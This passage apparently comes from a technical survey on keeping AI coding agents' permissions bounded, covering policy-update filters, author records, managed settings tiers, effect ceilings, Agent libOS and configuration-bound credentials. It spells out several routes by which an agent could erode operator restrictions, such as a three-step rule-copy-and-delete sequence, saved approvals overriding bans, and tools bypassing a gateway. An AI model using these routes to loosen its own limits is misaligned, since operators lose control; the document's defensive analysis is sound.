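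Under this condition, the monitor could automatically accept new restrictions in the coding agent's policy, but every real relaxation would still go to the operator. The policy denies by default, so a new `permit` rule shrinks the denied set unless it repeats existing permissions. The agent's earlier proposal, `permit agent write settings`, does not meet the condition.

A filter that checks only the update, and not the rules, must be stricter, accepting an update only if the condition holds for every possible policy. Such a filter refuses to delete any `forbid` rule, which can be useful. A filter that also checks the rules would accept the deletion of R3b, because the default already refuses the same requests. But R3b guards against later mistakes by the operator, which the theorem does not cover because it assumes that the operator changes nothing during the run.

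Policies that send some requests to a person for approval need a further condition, because an update can remove an approval step without changing which requests are denied. For changes that persist, Fei and colleagues order the outcomes from least to most strict as allow, ask and deny. They require that no request gets a less strict outcome than before, and the same proof applies to this condition.

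### How a new permission can weaken a restriction

Guarding only the prohibitions is not enough, because adding a `permit` rule can also lift a restriction. Where `forbid` overrides `permit` and a person decides whatever no rule covers, a new `permit` rule leaves the denied set unchanged. But other programs may read the same rules differently. A sandbox might treat the permitted web addresses as a complete list of what commands may contact, so every added address would lift a restriction. Fei and colleagues call each program that reads the rules a reader and include in *M(R)* everything that any reader refuses.

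In 20,000 simulated runs with random updates from three parties, the four filters that met their bounds kept all of the operator's restrictions. A filter that blocked only updates that deleted or replaced prohibitions lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs.

Permissions can also weaken a restriction in some harnesses, where the highest-ranked matching rule decides, or the last one in the list. When a person answers "always" to a prompt, the harness saves a `permit` rule that often covers more than the original request. For example, approval to delete one build file might become permission for every delete command. If that rule ranks above the operator's ban on deleting whole folders, the ban no longer works.

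Let *D* be the set of ranks of the operator's `forbid` rules, π*ₖ* the rank of the *k*th saved answer, and *g(c)* the set of requests that the harness permits after someone approves request *c*. If ties go to `forbid`, saving answers is safe for every such policy exactly when

π*ₖ* ≤ min *D* for every *k*, or *g(c)* = {*c*} for every *c*.

A saved rule cannot override a prohibition if it ranks no higher than any of them, and it cannot permit other requests if it covers only the approved one. A rule that meets neither condition outranks some possible prohibition and covers a second request *x*. If an operator has forbidden exactly *x* at that lower rank, the rule overrides the prohibition.

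The form of an update is therefore a poor guide to its effect. For example, replacing the list of prohibitions drops every prohibition that the new list leaves out, even though the change looks like a tightening of the policy.

### What a record of authors adds

Suppose the coding agent has read an untrusted web page and decides to stop itself from writing to memory until it has finished with the page. It adds the rule `forbid agent write memory` to the policy, and the filter accepts the change. Without a record of who wrote each rule, the agent can never remove this one, because the filter cannot distinguish it from the operator's rules.

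A record labels each rule with its author. Write *R*꜀ for the rules by author *c*, and *M*(*R*꜀) for what those rules refuse. Fei and colleagues show that a filter can then accept an update from party *e* whenever

*M*(*u*(*R*)꜀) ⊇ *M*(*R*꜀) for every author *c* other than *e*.

The operator's denied set never shrinks, because the other parties may not shrink it and the operator sends no updates during the run. *e* can still lift any restriction that comes only from its own rules. The agent can remove its temporary ban, but not R5.

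The condition has to hold for each author separately. It might seem enough to check, at each step, that the agent makes nothing possible that someone else's rule currently refuses. Suppose the operator adds a rule against storing untrusted text:

```
R11  forbid agent write memory when untrusted(context)
```

The agent can defeat the weaker check in three steps:

| The agent's update | Whose rules refuse the write afterwards | Step-by-step check | Check for each author |
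|---|---|---|---|
| Add a copy of R11 | operator's and agent's | accepts | accepts |
| Delete R11 | agent's | accepts, since the copy still refuses the write | refuses, since the operator's denied set shrinks |
| Delete the copy | nobody's | accepts, since only the agent's rule refused the write | – |

After the third step, R1 lets the agent write untrusted text to its memory, although no single step permitted anything that another author's rule still prohibited.

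A simpler filter checks that every rule an update deletes or replaces carries the sender's label, so it doesn't need to compare denied sets. It refuses some harmless edits to other parties' rules, but it gives the same protection and still lets each party lift its own restrictions. If a session goes wrong, labels also let the operator delete every rule the agent wrote without risking the deletion of an identical rule of the operator's.

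The protection works only between parties that the record distinguishes. If the agent and its sub-agents share a label, a filter cannot let each of them remove its own rules while preventing it from removing the others' rules. The agent and its sub-agents must also be unable to alter the record.

A record also cannot make the agent's new permissions safe. The theorem assumes that each author's prohibitions survive when the monitor combines all the rules. Under deny-overrides, `forbid` rules survive, but a default denial does not, because a `permit` rule from anyone lifts it for everyone.

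### The cost of an exact check

A filter that reads the rules has to check whether the remaining prohibitions cover a deleted one. This is easy when the patterns contain only one kind of wildcard. For example, say the operator forbids `git push *` and `git *`, where `*` stands for any text, and an update deletes the first rule. The filter can replace the deleted rule's wildcard with a character that appears in no rule, which gives `git push #`. `git *` matches this string, so it covers everything the deleted rule did. If no remaining rule matches the string, the deletion shrinks the denied set.

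File patterns often mix wildcards. In Claude Code's path rules, `?` stands for one character other than a slash, `*` for any text without a slash, and `**` for any text at all. Two rules can together cover a third that neither covers alone. For example, `log*` matches `log` with or without further characters. The pattern `log` covers the case without them and `log?*` covers the case with them, so a program has to check the two rules together to find that they cover `log*`.

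Fei and colleagues use this to prove that exact checking is co-NP-hard once patterns mix two or more kinds of wildcard. The pattern they delete has one gap for each variable in a logical formula. An empty gap stands for "false" and a filled one for "true", so the requests that matter correspond to all assignments of truth values. The formula is a list of alternatives, and each remaining rule covers the assignments that make one alternative true. The deletion is therefore harmless exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether it is true under every assignment is co-NP-hard.

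A filter can avoid the problem by accepting a deletion only if a single remaining rule covers the deleted one. This test is fast and never accepts a harmful deletion, though it rejects some harmless ones. It must also run separately on each set of settings files that a session might load. In the simulation, a version that pooled all the files lost an operator's restriction in 238 of 20,000 runs, because the rule that covered the deleted one was missing in a later session or another project.

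### How well the bounds predict real systems

In the theory, three facts about a design determine whether it preserves the operator's restrictions: what an outside party may change, how each reader combines rules, and whether the harness records authors. Fei and colleagues used these facts to predict the behaviour of thirteen permission designs in ten agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agents opencode and Goose.

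| What an outside party may do | Predicted safe | Predicted unsafe | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules or settings directly | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Have its approvals saved as rules | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace the program that decides | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In Codex, the split case, the permission check was safe but the sandbox was not. All thirteen predictions were correct. The researchers ran nine of the designs on two releases each and checked the other four against the source code or a published policy model. They wrote down five of the predictions, covering four systems, before running anything.

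The theory's most exact prediction concerned Gemini CLI, which gives a saved approval a priority of 950. When both rules are in the user's settings, the operator's prohibition should fail if its priority is below 950 and hold if it is 950 or higher. Tests at eight priorities all matched this prediction.

These results support the theory's account of how permission systems behave. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because the team chose the designs and the paper is a preprint. No test involved an agent proposing changes to its own policy.

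The researchers also checked what a stricter filter would break in 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's community marketplace for Claude Code. Of these, 253 could answer permission prompts, but only two sent policy updates, and both would keep working under the proposed filter. Refusing updates that loosen restrictions would therefore cause plugin users almost no disruption. An agent that maintains its own tools and memory may request such updates far more often.

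### Changes that an agent drafts and a person approves

Changes that loosen the policy go to the operator, who may approve one without understanding it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) calls the underlying problem the authorship hazard, in which an agent drafts the rules that will bind agents like itself and an honest person puts them into force. The paper discusses this hazard in dataspaces, which are networks of companies that share data under machine-readable contracts.

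Lee and Lee propose that an agent should be subject to the policy and may write the text of its rules, but should never be able to make a rule binding. Publishing a rule requires an approval token from a service that agents cannot address. No sequence of the agent's own actions can then change the policy, which settles the safety question. Lee and Lee acknowledge that this is the smaller part of the problem, because the agent still influences what the person approves. Administrative models such as ARBAC97 don't represent this influence, since they control who may change an assignment, not who wrote the text that the administrator adopted.

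Coding agents also face this risk. Fei and colleagues cite a study in which text in a repository led an agent to propose an overly broad permission. A person approved the permission, and the harness then kept it.

Lee and Lee tested how many risky drafts an automatic check would flag for closer review. They generated 90 single edits to a sample contract and compared the outcome of 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. Seventy-five edits changed what the policy allowed or weakened a duty. The check looked for changes such as a new permission or a deleted duty. With its conditions read literally, the check missed 33 of the 69 harmful edits to the policy's text, such as edits that narrowed a prohibition without deleting it. When the conditions covered any relaxation, the check missed none, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

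The other six harmful edits changed how data fields were classified and left the policy's text unchanged. The contract required the provider to anonymise all fields in the most sensitive class, and each edit moved one field to a lower class. The duty then covered two fields instead of three, and in one case 80 requests that the policy had refused became permissible. A check that compares only the old and new policy cannot detect this. The proposed remedy, treating any reclassification as a change to the policy, flagged all six edits, but Lee and Lee have not yet built the registry it requires.

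The coding agent's policy depends on outside facts in the same way. R2 allows any tool that satisfies `signed(t)`, so adding a tool to the signed list changes what the agent may do without altering R2. If the agent could decide which updates satisfy `security(u)`, it could avoid the duty in R4. The denied set must therefore account for every fact the rules depend on, and the agent must not be able to write those facts.

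For the review itself, Lee and Lee propose that:

- each draft appears as a comparison with the rules now in force;
- two people review any flagged draft;
- a limit applies to how many flagged drafts one person may handle in a period;
- each approval works once, and only for the exact text that the person approved.

The last condition stops anyone from altering a draft after approval, but it does not help if the reviewer's screen shows different text from what the program reads.

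Reviewing the drafts could require many staff. In simulations with the stricter check, a central team needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending on how many drafts they sent. These figures are rough because the number of flagged drafts came from an artificial set. The study also did not measure whether reviewers notice what is wrong with a flagged draft, and the value of the arrangement depends on that. The same team produced all the edits and checks and tested them on its own model of the rules.

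### Settings that the agent cannot write

Several coding agents put the idea of a higher rule into practice by dividing their settings into levels. Anthropic documents five for Claude Code. From highest to lowest, they are the organisation's managed settings, command-line options, the user's personal file for the project, the project's shared file, and the user's general file. For most settings, the value set at the highest level applies. Lists of permission rules are combined instead, so a lower file can add rules but cannot remove those in a higher one. If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the approval in the personal project file.

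According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, nothing at a lower level overrides a managed value, although for a few security settings a stricter value set at a lower level still applies. Users can add their own `permit` rules unless the organisation turns on an option to ignore all permission rules outside the managed settings. This also removes users' prohibitions, so administrators have to copy any they rely on into the managed file. Fei and colleagues tested a prohibition in the managed settings and found that it held.

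The operating system protects this tier. On Linux, the managed file is in a system folder that ordinary users can't write to. Anthropic notes that a local administrator can edit the file. An agent's commands normally run with the rights of the person who started it, so the agent can't edit the file either unless that person is an administrator. But ordinary users can write to two of the places where Claude Code looks for managed settings: one part of the Windows registry and the settings folder in Windows' built-in Linux environment.

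Tiers also differ in what happens when the harness cannot read the rules. If Claude Code can't interpret a managed list of prohibitions, it withholds the permissions written beside that list. This is safer than what Cedar does, which is to ignore a `forbid` rule that produces an error. But if the operating system denies Claude Code access to the managed file and no other managed source supplies a policy, sessions start without the file's rules.

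OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as of June 2026, distinguishes Codex defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they cannot override. Command rules in the requirements can require approval for a command or forbid it, but they cannot allow one. The strictest matching rule applies, so these rules can only add to the commands that need approval or are refused. However, if Codex cannot fetch requirements that an organisation delivers over the internet and has no valid stored copy, it runs without them.

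Docker's *Permissions* describes two levels of permissions for Docker Agent, one in the user's own file and one in the file that comes with an agent. A prohibition in either file overrides a permission in the other, so an agent's author cannot undo the user's prohibitions. Both are ordinary files, though, and Docker warns against relying on these permissions as a security boundary for untrusted agents.

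### An amendment rule for the coding agent

The operator can now let the monitor apply some of the agent's proposals:

```
R12  permit monitor apply(u) policy
         when queued(u) and restrictsOnly(u, author(u))
              and deletesOnly(u, author(u))
              and blocksNoDuty(u)
         then policy := u(policy)
```

The condition `restrictsOnly` means that every rule *u* adds is a `forbid` rule whose subject is the author of *u*. `deletesOnly` means that every rule *u* deletes or replaces has that author's label. The monitor labels each new rule, so the agent cannot label a rule as someone else's.

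R3b applies only to the agent, so it does not restrict policy changes that the monitor writes under R12. The protection therefore depends entirely on R12's conditions. R12 is an operator's rule, so no proposal that passes through R12 can change R12. R3b, R5, R11 and R12 belong in a managed tier, where the agent could not edit them even with a shell command that bypassed the monitor.

The denied-set bound covers only some of these conditions, because it only prevents the loss of restrictions. An agent could add `forbid operator write tools`, which enlarges the denied set and locks the operator out of the registry. `restrictsOnly` prevents this by letting each party add only restrictions on itself. The agent could also add `forbid agent install tools`, which would make its duty under R4 impossible to fulfil. `blocksNoDuty` prevents this by rejecting any rule that matches an action that a `require`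 rule makes mandatory.

Proposals that loosen the policy stay in the queue for the operator to review. Each may look reasonable alone, but together they may permit far more than anyone intended. This is a reason to set a fixed ceiling on effects as well as review each change. The agent could also accidentally lock itself out of changing the policy. If it adds `forbid agent propose policy`, it can no longer propose removing that rule, and only the operator can remove it.

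## Keeping authority bounded while the agent changes

R12 controls changes to the policy's text. A policy can also become unsuitable while its text stays the same, because the agent or the task has changed since the operator wrote it. For example, the user of Zhang and Zhang's coding agent authorizes it only to diagnose a failing test. During the session, the agent stores untrusted tool output as a rule for itself, and it may also replace a local test routine with one that uses the network, or hand the next phase to a sub-agent that makes releases. If the session's permissions stay in force, they apply to the changed agent, although the user judged only the original one.

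Coding agents already have this problem with saved approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traces through the source code of several agents what they match a saved approval against. Codex matches the opening arguments of the command, Gemini CLI only the command's root, and Goose only the tool's identity. None of these keys identifies the model, the memory or the task, so the approval still applies after all three have changed.

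### Why a fixed grant fails

A grant is an act by which the operator gives an agent authority for a task. Zhang and Zhang argue that no fixed amount of authority suits a whole task, because what the task needs can change. They define the need at step *q* in state *S* as a family of sets of effects:

*Need(S, q) = {X : some plan completes q from S, with Req(a) ⊆ X for every action a in the plan}*

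As before, *Req(a)* is the set of protected effects that action *a* requests. The need is a family of sets because different plans may require different effects.

Suppose the step is to run the tests. If the agent replaces its local test runner with one that also reports to a remote server, and keeps no local alternative, every plan now requires network access. The authority needed falls if a local analyser replaces a check that runs over the network. It can also change without rising or falling, for instance if the only old plan read a local credential and the only new one calls a remote service instead.

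The authority the agent needs can change even when all its components stay the same. When the agent finishes testing and pushes its work to a shared branch, it has to update a remote repository, which no earlier step required. Comparing its tool registry before and after would not show this change.

A broad grant covers every step, but it gives the agent more authority than it needs for most of the task. Every later version of the agent also holds that authority, including one that an attacker has altered. With a narrow grant, the agent has to stop and ask the operator each time a step needs more authority. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests tire people and lead them to choose "remember my approval", which brings back the broad grant.

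An agent's stated need also cannot be the only basis for its authority. The agent works out that need from its own state and plans, so an attacker who alters the state could also raise the agent's authority.

### An effect ceiling and a transition envelope

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a grant fixes three things when the operator issues it:

- an effect ceiling *B*, the set of all effects that can ever be available under the grant;
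- an initial authority *P*₀, which is a subset of *B*;
- a transition envelope, the list of changes to the agent or its task that the grant survives.

As the task proceeds, the harness can propose a different authority *P′*ₜ. The monitor makes active only the part of it that lies within the ceiling:

*P*ₜ = *P′*ₜ ∩ *B*

The monitor always accepts a reduction. An increase, or an exchange of one effect for another, must also meet an evidence condition written into the grant. Only a new grant from the operator can replace *B*.

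The monitor also labels each change to the agent or the task. The grant stays live as long as every label since it was issued is in the envelope. Otherwise, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action. An action can proceed only if it has a live grant, *Req(a)* ⊆ *P*ₜ, and it respects any limits on delegation or the number of actions.

The coding agent's grant could look like this:

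```
grant G to agent
  ceiling   edit(source), run(tests), write(memory), write(settings),
            add(tools), install(tools), propose(policy),
            push(workBranch), publish(preview)
  initial   ceiling without push(workBranch), publish(preview)
  envelope  trustedNote, settingsEdit, signedTool, signedUpdate,
            ownRestriction, startReview
```

These conditions apply in addition to the policy. A request needs a matching `permit` rule, no matching `forbid` rule, a live grant, and active authority that covers its effects. If the operator accepts several reasonable-looking proposals that together would otherwise let the agent deploy to the live server, the agent still cannot deploy, because the ceiling does not include deployment to that server.

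The envelope and the ceiling are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Proposed authority within the ceiling | Proposed authority above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in the envelope** | The grant continues. The agent adds a signed code checker and goes on working. | The grant continues, but the monitor removes the excess. The agent adds a signed deployment tool, and the harness proposes the right to deploy. |
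| **Change outside the envelope** | The monitor suspends the grant. The operator's supplier switches the model, and the agent asks for nothing new. | The monitor suspends the grant. The model changes, and the harness proposes the right to deploy. |

An ordinary limit on effects would miss the lower-left case, because a new model may use exactly the same effects as the old one even though it is not the agent the operator approved.

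The envelope has to stay fixed for the life of the grant. If it shrank whenever active authority shrank, a change that was acceptable when it happened could later count as a violation, and an agent could lose its grant for giving up a right it no longer needed.

### Six classes of change

To write an envelope, the operator has to know which changes to look for. Zhang and Zhang list six classes:

| Class | Example for the coding agent | Why the grant may no longer fit | Usual response |
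|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | a new model, instruction or hook | something else now selects the actions | measure the agent again, and continue only if the change is in the envelope |
| Capability | a new tool, credential or network connection | the agent may be able to reach new effects | recalculate its authority |
| Delegation | a new sub-agent, or a new model for an old one | the operator never judged the new subject | give it a reduced share, tied to its subtask |
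| Task or phase | testing ends and pushing begins | the next action is harder to undo | tie authority to the phase |
| Trust context | text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | an outsider may now be steering the agent | track where the text came from, and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | a weaker sandbox or approval policy | a safeguard the operator relied on has changed | refuse, and require a route outside the agent's control |

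The classes overlap. For example, a memory entry that becomes a reusable instruction changes both the control state and the trust context. A change's class also doesn't determine the response on its own, since a model upgrade might be routine under one grant but terminate another.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar position by a different method. It compares the state before a change with the proposed state after it, then classifies the change as irrelevant to authorization, relevant without altering authority, or altering authority. It treats a skill that the agent learned by itself like any other change. This method can classify changes that nobody listed in advance, but it needs a reliable way to work out their consequences. An envelope needs only correct labels, but it suspends the grant for some harmless changes.

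### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent cannot take its effects beyond the ceilings. The theorem has four premises:

1. Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted.
2. For every admitted action, *Eff(S, a)* ⊆ *Req(a)*, so its real effects are among those it requested.
3. All active authority, including authority passed to sub-agents, lies within a ceiling that the operator issued.
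4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

It follows that every protected effect lies within at least one of the operator's ceilings.

For the proof, take any action *a* that the monitor admits under a grant with ceiling *B*. Then

*Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P*ₜ *⊆ B*

The first inclusion is premise 2. The second holds because the monitor tests for it, and by premise 4 the agent cannot change that test. The third holds because the monitor intersects every proposal with *B* or, for a sub-agent, because of premise 3. By premise 1, every protected effect comes from an admitted action, so the argument covers them all.

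The proof is short, and most of the difficulty lies in making the premises true.

**Complete mediation.** *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs outside the agent's machine and checks the agent's tool calls. The paper acknowledges that the gateway governs only the tools routed through it, and proposes three remedies for tools that bypass it. A program can scan the agent's configuration and fail if it finds built-in tools that overlap with the gateway. The operator can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. The strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which inserts them into a call only after authorizing it, so that a tool that bypasses the gateway has none to use.

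**Requests that bound real effects.** Suppose the coding agent installs a tool that can use the network, and the harness reloads its configuration without telling the monitor. The agent then runs the tests and sends their output to an outside server. The request lists only a local test, so the monitor admits it and the data leaves the machine. The monitor has applied its rules correctly to an out-of-date picture of the agent. It will admit every such request, so the number of effects outside the ceiling has no limit. Zhang and Zhang use this construction to show that the other premises can't make up for the missing one.

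Their more detailed version of the theorem therefore requires that the monitor never underestimate what the agent could bring about by chaining permitted actions. An exact calculation is impossible if the agent has a shell, because it would require predicting what arbitrary programs do. A cautious estimate is possible, but it will sometimes lead the monitor to stop a harmless action.

Even a complete record of labels isn't enough to keep an agent's authority bounded. An envelope might allow both a new dependency and a settings edit that are harmless separately but together open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main open problem in their model.

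**Attenuating delegation.** Premise 3 holds if each sub-agent receives only the authority that its parent has and its subtask needs. The chain of delegation must also be finite, so that following it upwards always leads to a grant from the operator. The monitor must attribute each action to a single grant that allows it. Otherwise, an agent could combine two narrow grants to justify an action that neither allows.

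In the detailed model, a grant lists types of effect and resources separately, and allows every listed type on every listed resource. If an operator wants the agent to read the log and write to its memory, a single grant for {read, write} and {log, memory} would also allow it to write to the log, so the operator needs one grant for reading the log and another for writing to memory.

The theorem assumes **a monitor the agent cannot alter**, including its program, stored grants and log. If ordinary task authority lets the agent weaken the approval policy or the audit trail, the theorem no longer applies. The ceiling and the envelope should therefore be stored where the agent cannot write.

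Even when every premise is true, the theorem covers only individual effects, not the flow of information between them. An agent allowed to read a secret under one grant and send messages under another could send the secret in a message. Preventing that requires labels on data, such as those Tether uses.

Zhang and Zhang present their model as a formalization and report no measurements, so they do not show how often grants outlive the agent they were meant for or how often an envelope would interrupt useful work. They also give no general method for choosing *B*. The guarantee means little if *B* is too high, and the agent keeps stopping if *B* is too low.

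### Evidence below the ceiling

Grant G could let the agent push to its work branches once all tests pass. But the agent can edit the tests, so an attacker who controls the agent can obtain the right to push whenever they like.

Zhang and Zhang accept this because false evidence can at worst raise active authority to the ceiling, which the operator has already agreed to. Evidence from the agent can therefore help decide how much authority it has at a given moment, but it must never raise *B*, since *B* would then depend on the party it is meant to restrain.

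They also show how to calculate a tighter bound. Let *U* be the smallest set of authorities such that:

- *U* contains the initial authority;
- if *U* contains an authority, it contains every smaller one;
- if the agent could produce the evidence for a further authority while acting within *U*, then *U* contains that authority too, cut down to the ceiling.

All effects under the grant lie within the authorities in *U*. Suppose grant G requires passing tests for a push and a release manager's signature for publishing a preview. The agent can produce the test results itself, so *U* includes the right to push. It cannot produce the signature, so *U* excludes publishing until a release manager signs, which keeps *U* below the ceiling. If the agent could produce all the evidence, *U* would reach the ceiling and the evidence conditions would add no protection against an attacker.

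The third condition is hard to check in practice, because doing so means working out everything an agent with a shell could do. The ceiling is a safe substitute that needs no calculation.

Some organisations give agents more independence as they build up a good record, and remove the last limits at the final stage. Zhang and Zhang object that if the agent can produce the record, such a system guarantees only the limits of the highest stage the agent can reach, whatever its current stage. They still see a use for performance records below a fixed ceiling, where the records may reduce the harm from honest mistakes. Authority earned this way tends to accumulate, so they suggest withdrawing rights that the agent has not used for some time. This reduces exposure but doesn't change the guarantee, because the agent can earn the rights back.

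### Agent libOS

Zhang (2026), who is not one of the theorem's two authors, describes a working system with a similar separation in *Agent libOS*. Agent libOS is a runtime, the software that runs the agent and carries out its requests to use files, Git, the shell and remote services. An agent in it can load skills, write its own tools, start child processes, and save its state as a template for new agents.

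Write *A* for the actions that the agent's model can see and request, *C* for its authority over resources that already exist or are external, and *M* for the ceiling set for its task. If Δ⁺ marks an enlargement, the system's main rule is

*Δ⁺A ⇏ Δ⁺C* and *Δ⁺A ⇏ Δ⁺M*

where ⇏ means "does not imply". New skills and tools are affordances, and bring no authority by themselves. The people who run the system can still grant more authority deliberately.

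For example, loading a skill for Git adds instructions and makes Git tools visible, but gives the agent no right to access the repository. A tool that the agent writes for itself can reach the runtime only through a single system call, which goes through the same checks as calls from the built-in tools. Hiding a tool from the model doesn't disable it, so a short list of visible tools is a convenience and not a security measure. The rule has exceptions for new resources, since an agent receives access to any object it creates, and a trusted template may give a new agent a private copy of some files.

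The runtime admits an operation only if all of these hold:

- the agent's process is active;
- the agent has a capability, meaning a recorded right, for that operation on that resource;
- the operation is within any ceiling for the task;
- the policy or a person approves it;
- enough of the budget is left;
- the operation goes through one of the runtime's defined functions.

No condition can replace another. A person's approval does not give the agent a capability it lacks. Log entries and past results never count as permission, which takes the principle about evidence further than Zhang and Zhang do. A separate check controls where labelled data may go, so a right to push to a repository does not include a right to push a secret to it.

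Agent libOS offers the model a fixed set of typed Git operations instead of Git's command line, because the command line accepts options, hooks and settings that can run other programs or choose other destinations. Like the typed tools described earlier, these operations make it more likely that a request shows its real effects.

The system differs from the ceiling-and-envelope model in two ways. A task ceiling restricts later grants only if someone has explicitly written one. The system also has no general transition envelope, although its long-running tasks have something close to one. These tasks can continue automatically after the agent loads a skill in a single, separate step, but they wait for a person after any other change to the agent's tools, skills, template or providers.

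The main evaluation runs 33 scripted tasks, many of which try to gain authority through skills, new tools, child processes or saved states. It compares the full system with simpler designs and with versions that lack one protection:

| Version | Safe tasks | Unauthorized effects among those performed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools called directly | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
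| Tools with a confirmation step | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Filter by category of tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Full system without separate memory areas | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Full system without reduced rights for child processes | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |

The full system also refused none of the 119 permitted effects, while the filter by category refused 15 of 24. The results show that the checks work as designed on these cases and that removing a protection has the expected effect. Zhang does not present them as an estimate of risk in open use. The scripts fix the agent's actions in advance, so the tests did not include a model searching for ways around the checks. The simpler designs are deliberately basic versions written for the comparison. In a smaller test with a real model, all 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks, but they covered only one model configuration and four kinds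 of workflow.

Zhang also states that Agent libOS is not an operating-system sandbox. A shell or other native program that the agent is authorized to run can act with the full rights of the host account, outside the runtime's checks. Hidden instructions in a file may still change the agent's plan and lead it to do harm within its rights.

### Credentials tied to a configuration

An envelope works only if the monitor detects changes. One way to detect them is to tie the agent's credentials to a hash of its configuration. A hash is a short code calculated from a text or file, and in practice any change to the original produces a different code.

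Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, applies this to tools. Suppose an agent has a certificate for generating code and running unit tests, then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary certificate stays valid. Zhou's certificate names the approved model and contains a hash of the agent's tools, with the identifier, version, code hash and permissions of each. A verifier calculates the hash again when the agent requests access, and refuses if

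*H(t) ≠ H*꜀ₑᵣₜ

where *H(t)* is the hash now and *H*꜀ₑᵣₜ the one in the certificate. The agent needs a new authorization after any change to its tools. In the basic version, verification takes about 97 microseconds.

For a closed-source tool, Zhou computes the fingerprint by hashing the tool's public description, since the code is not available. The supplier can therefore change what the tool does without changing the fingerprint.

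A tool can also change after the model chooses it but before the call runs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives each tool a signed credential tied to its description, its program and the edition of the catalogue that the model saw. The host attaches the credential from that edition to the model's call, not the latest one. If the two no longer match, the call fails before it reaches the tool.

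Checking the model is harder when it runs on a supplier's computers. Zhou proposes repeating some recorded calls and comparing the answers. A substitute model that gives a detectably different answer on a share ε of calls passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the verifier can rule out, at significance level α, any share above

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With 100 checks and α = 0.05, this is about 3%. But even an unchanged model does not always repeat its answers exactly. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that this variation differed by a factor of 5.8 across them, so replay works better for some models than others.

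### The difficulty of fingerprinting instructions

Several proposals include the agent's instructions in the fingerprint. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) bases an agent's identity on a checksum of its prompt, tools and configuration. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), a draft proposed as an internet standard, uses a similar hash and claims that it uniquely identifies the agent's "behavioral specification". *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), another draft, covers a hash of the model but leaves prompts and tools as possible later additions.

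Checking the prompt does stop one kind of attack. In tests for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an attacker replaced the agent's standing instructions. Without a check, the attack failed only 27% of the time, when the model refused to follow the new text. Checking the prompt against a hash of the approved version stopped the attack in every test. This check doesn't detect instructions hidden in a document the agent reads later, because they leave the standing prompt unchanged.

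A hash does not reliably identify an agent's behaviour. Suppose the coding agent's instructions contain the line "Ask before deleting a file". Changing "a file" to "any file" makes little difference, while changing "before" to "after" removes the safeguard. The hash changes in both cases but does not show which edit matters. If the hash does not cover the agent's memory, it also stays the same when a dangerous rule is added there.

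Including the memory would not solve the problem, because R1 lets the coding agent write notes and each note would invalidate its credentials. Zhou leaves out memory and user preferences for this reason, treating them as context that affects which actions the agent chooses, not which actions it can take. But Zhou also points out that the model receives tool definitions and user context as the same kind of text. Although the harness can separate the two when it calculates a hash, a memory entry can still influence the model as strongly as an instruction.

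An alternative is to compare behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) runs the original agent several times to measure how much its behaviour normally varies, then repeats the tasks with a new model and the same external files. If the difference exceeds the normal variation on any measured dimension, the agent has not kept its identity. The assessment can use the agent's own report, a separate model as judge, or a program that compares decisions with correct answers. The choice matters because an agent may still state a commitment it no longer follows.

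A behavioural test can accept a harmless rewording and detect a harmful change that leaves the prompt intact. However, it covers only the situations tested, and it is too slow to run before every action. The coding agent's monitor can therefore use a fingerprint to detect changes and the envelope to decide what to do about them:

```
fingerprint of G   model, instructions, tools, settings, policy
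```

If the fingerprint changes and the monitor can match the difference to a labelled change in the envelope, the monitor records the new fingerprint and the grant continues. If it cannot find a match, for instance because the harness loaded a tool without reporting it, the monitor suspends the grant. For a new model or a rewritten prompt, the operator can run behavioural tests before issuing a new grant. The fingerprint does not cover the memory, so the memory's protection depends on R11, which stops the agent from storing notes while its context is untrusted.

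Suspension also affects the agent's duties. While its grant is suspended, the agent cannot install security updates, although R4 may require it to. Simply waiving the duty would let the agent escape it by making a change outside the envelope. The operator can instead limit R4 to times when the grant is alive and take over the work at other times:

```
R4   require agent install(u) tools
         when security(u) and signed(u) and alive(G)
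         within 24h of release(u)
R13  require operator install(u) tools
         when security(u) and signed(u) and not alive(G)
         within 24h of the later of release(u), suspension(G)
```

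## Delegation to sub-agents and successor versions

Grant G covers a single agent. The coding agent may start sub-agents to do part of its work, and a new version will eventually replace it. Each sub-agent or new version needs some of the coding agent's authority, and the rules must state how much it gets and what the coding agent keeps.

### Delegation as a statement that counts for another

Authorization languages usually treat delegation as a matter of whose statements count. In an older version, one principal "speaks for" another, so whatever the first says about access counts as if the second had said it. SecPAL, a policy language from Microsoft Research (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006), limits this to particular kinds of statement. A SecPAL policy is a set of signed statements of the form `A says fact if conditions`.

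Suppose the operator lets the coding agent decide who may edit the documentation, and the agent names a sub-agent called Helper:

```
Operator says Agent can say0 x can edit Docs
Agent    says Helper can edit Docs
```

Here `x` stands for any principal. Under SecPAL's delegation rule, if A says B can say a fact, and B says it, then A says it too. The two statements therefore imply `Operator says Helper can edit Docs`, so the monitor lets Helper edit.

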